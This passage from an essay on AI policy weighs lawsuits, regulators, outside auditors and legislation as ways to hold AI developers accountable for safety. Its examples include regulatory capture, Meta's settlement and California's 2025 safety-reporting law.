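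Regulators are vulnerable to capture, too. A company has much more to gain from weak rules than any member of the public has to lose, so it lobbies harder, and officials come to depend on its expertise. This fits Olson's account of small and large groups. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. On the EA Forum, the supporter of copyright suits thought lawsuits were safer from such influence because a company in court can only try to win. But companies can also get the law changed, as the gun makers did.

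Legislation can be as slow as litigation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims, but the EU never adopted it. In the United States, Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* that Meta's settlement delivered protections that lawmakers had "long sought but could not require". But Platformer, a technology newsletter, argued that Congress, not the social media companies, should decide whether apps may send teenagers notifications late at night.

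Outside auditors might act sooner than an agency. Wilf-Townsend lists them among the alternatives to litigation, along with agency rules, clear limits on liability, and faster court procedures. Auditors can examine a model before its release, and they need expertise more than legal authority. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. Meta's settlement partly solves this problem by requiring the states to approve the auditor. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and no test can yet establish that a powerful model is safe.

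Lawsuits and rules can also strengthen each other. A suit can force a company to reveal internal documents that a regulator never thought to ask for, as discovery did with Meta's messages about pirated books. A rule that requires developers to keep test results or report accidents gives later plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise lack. But suits can also reduce openness, since legal risk has led developers to share less about their training data.

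Legislatures created much of copyright's force. Congress set the damages, including the maximum for wilful infringement, and gave owners a register that proves what they own. Congress could do the same for safety. California took a small step in 2025 with a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, slightly less than a company risks for wilfully pirating seven registered books.
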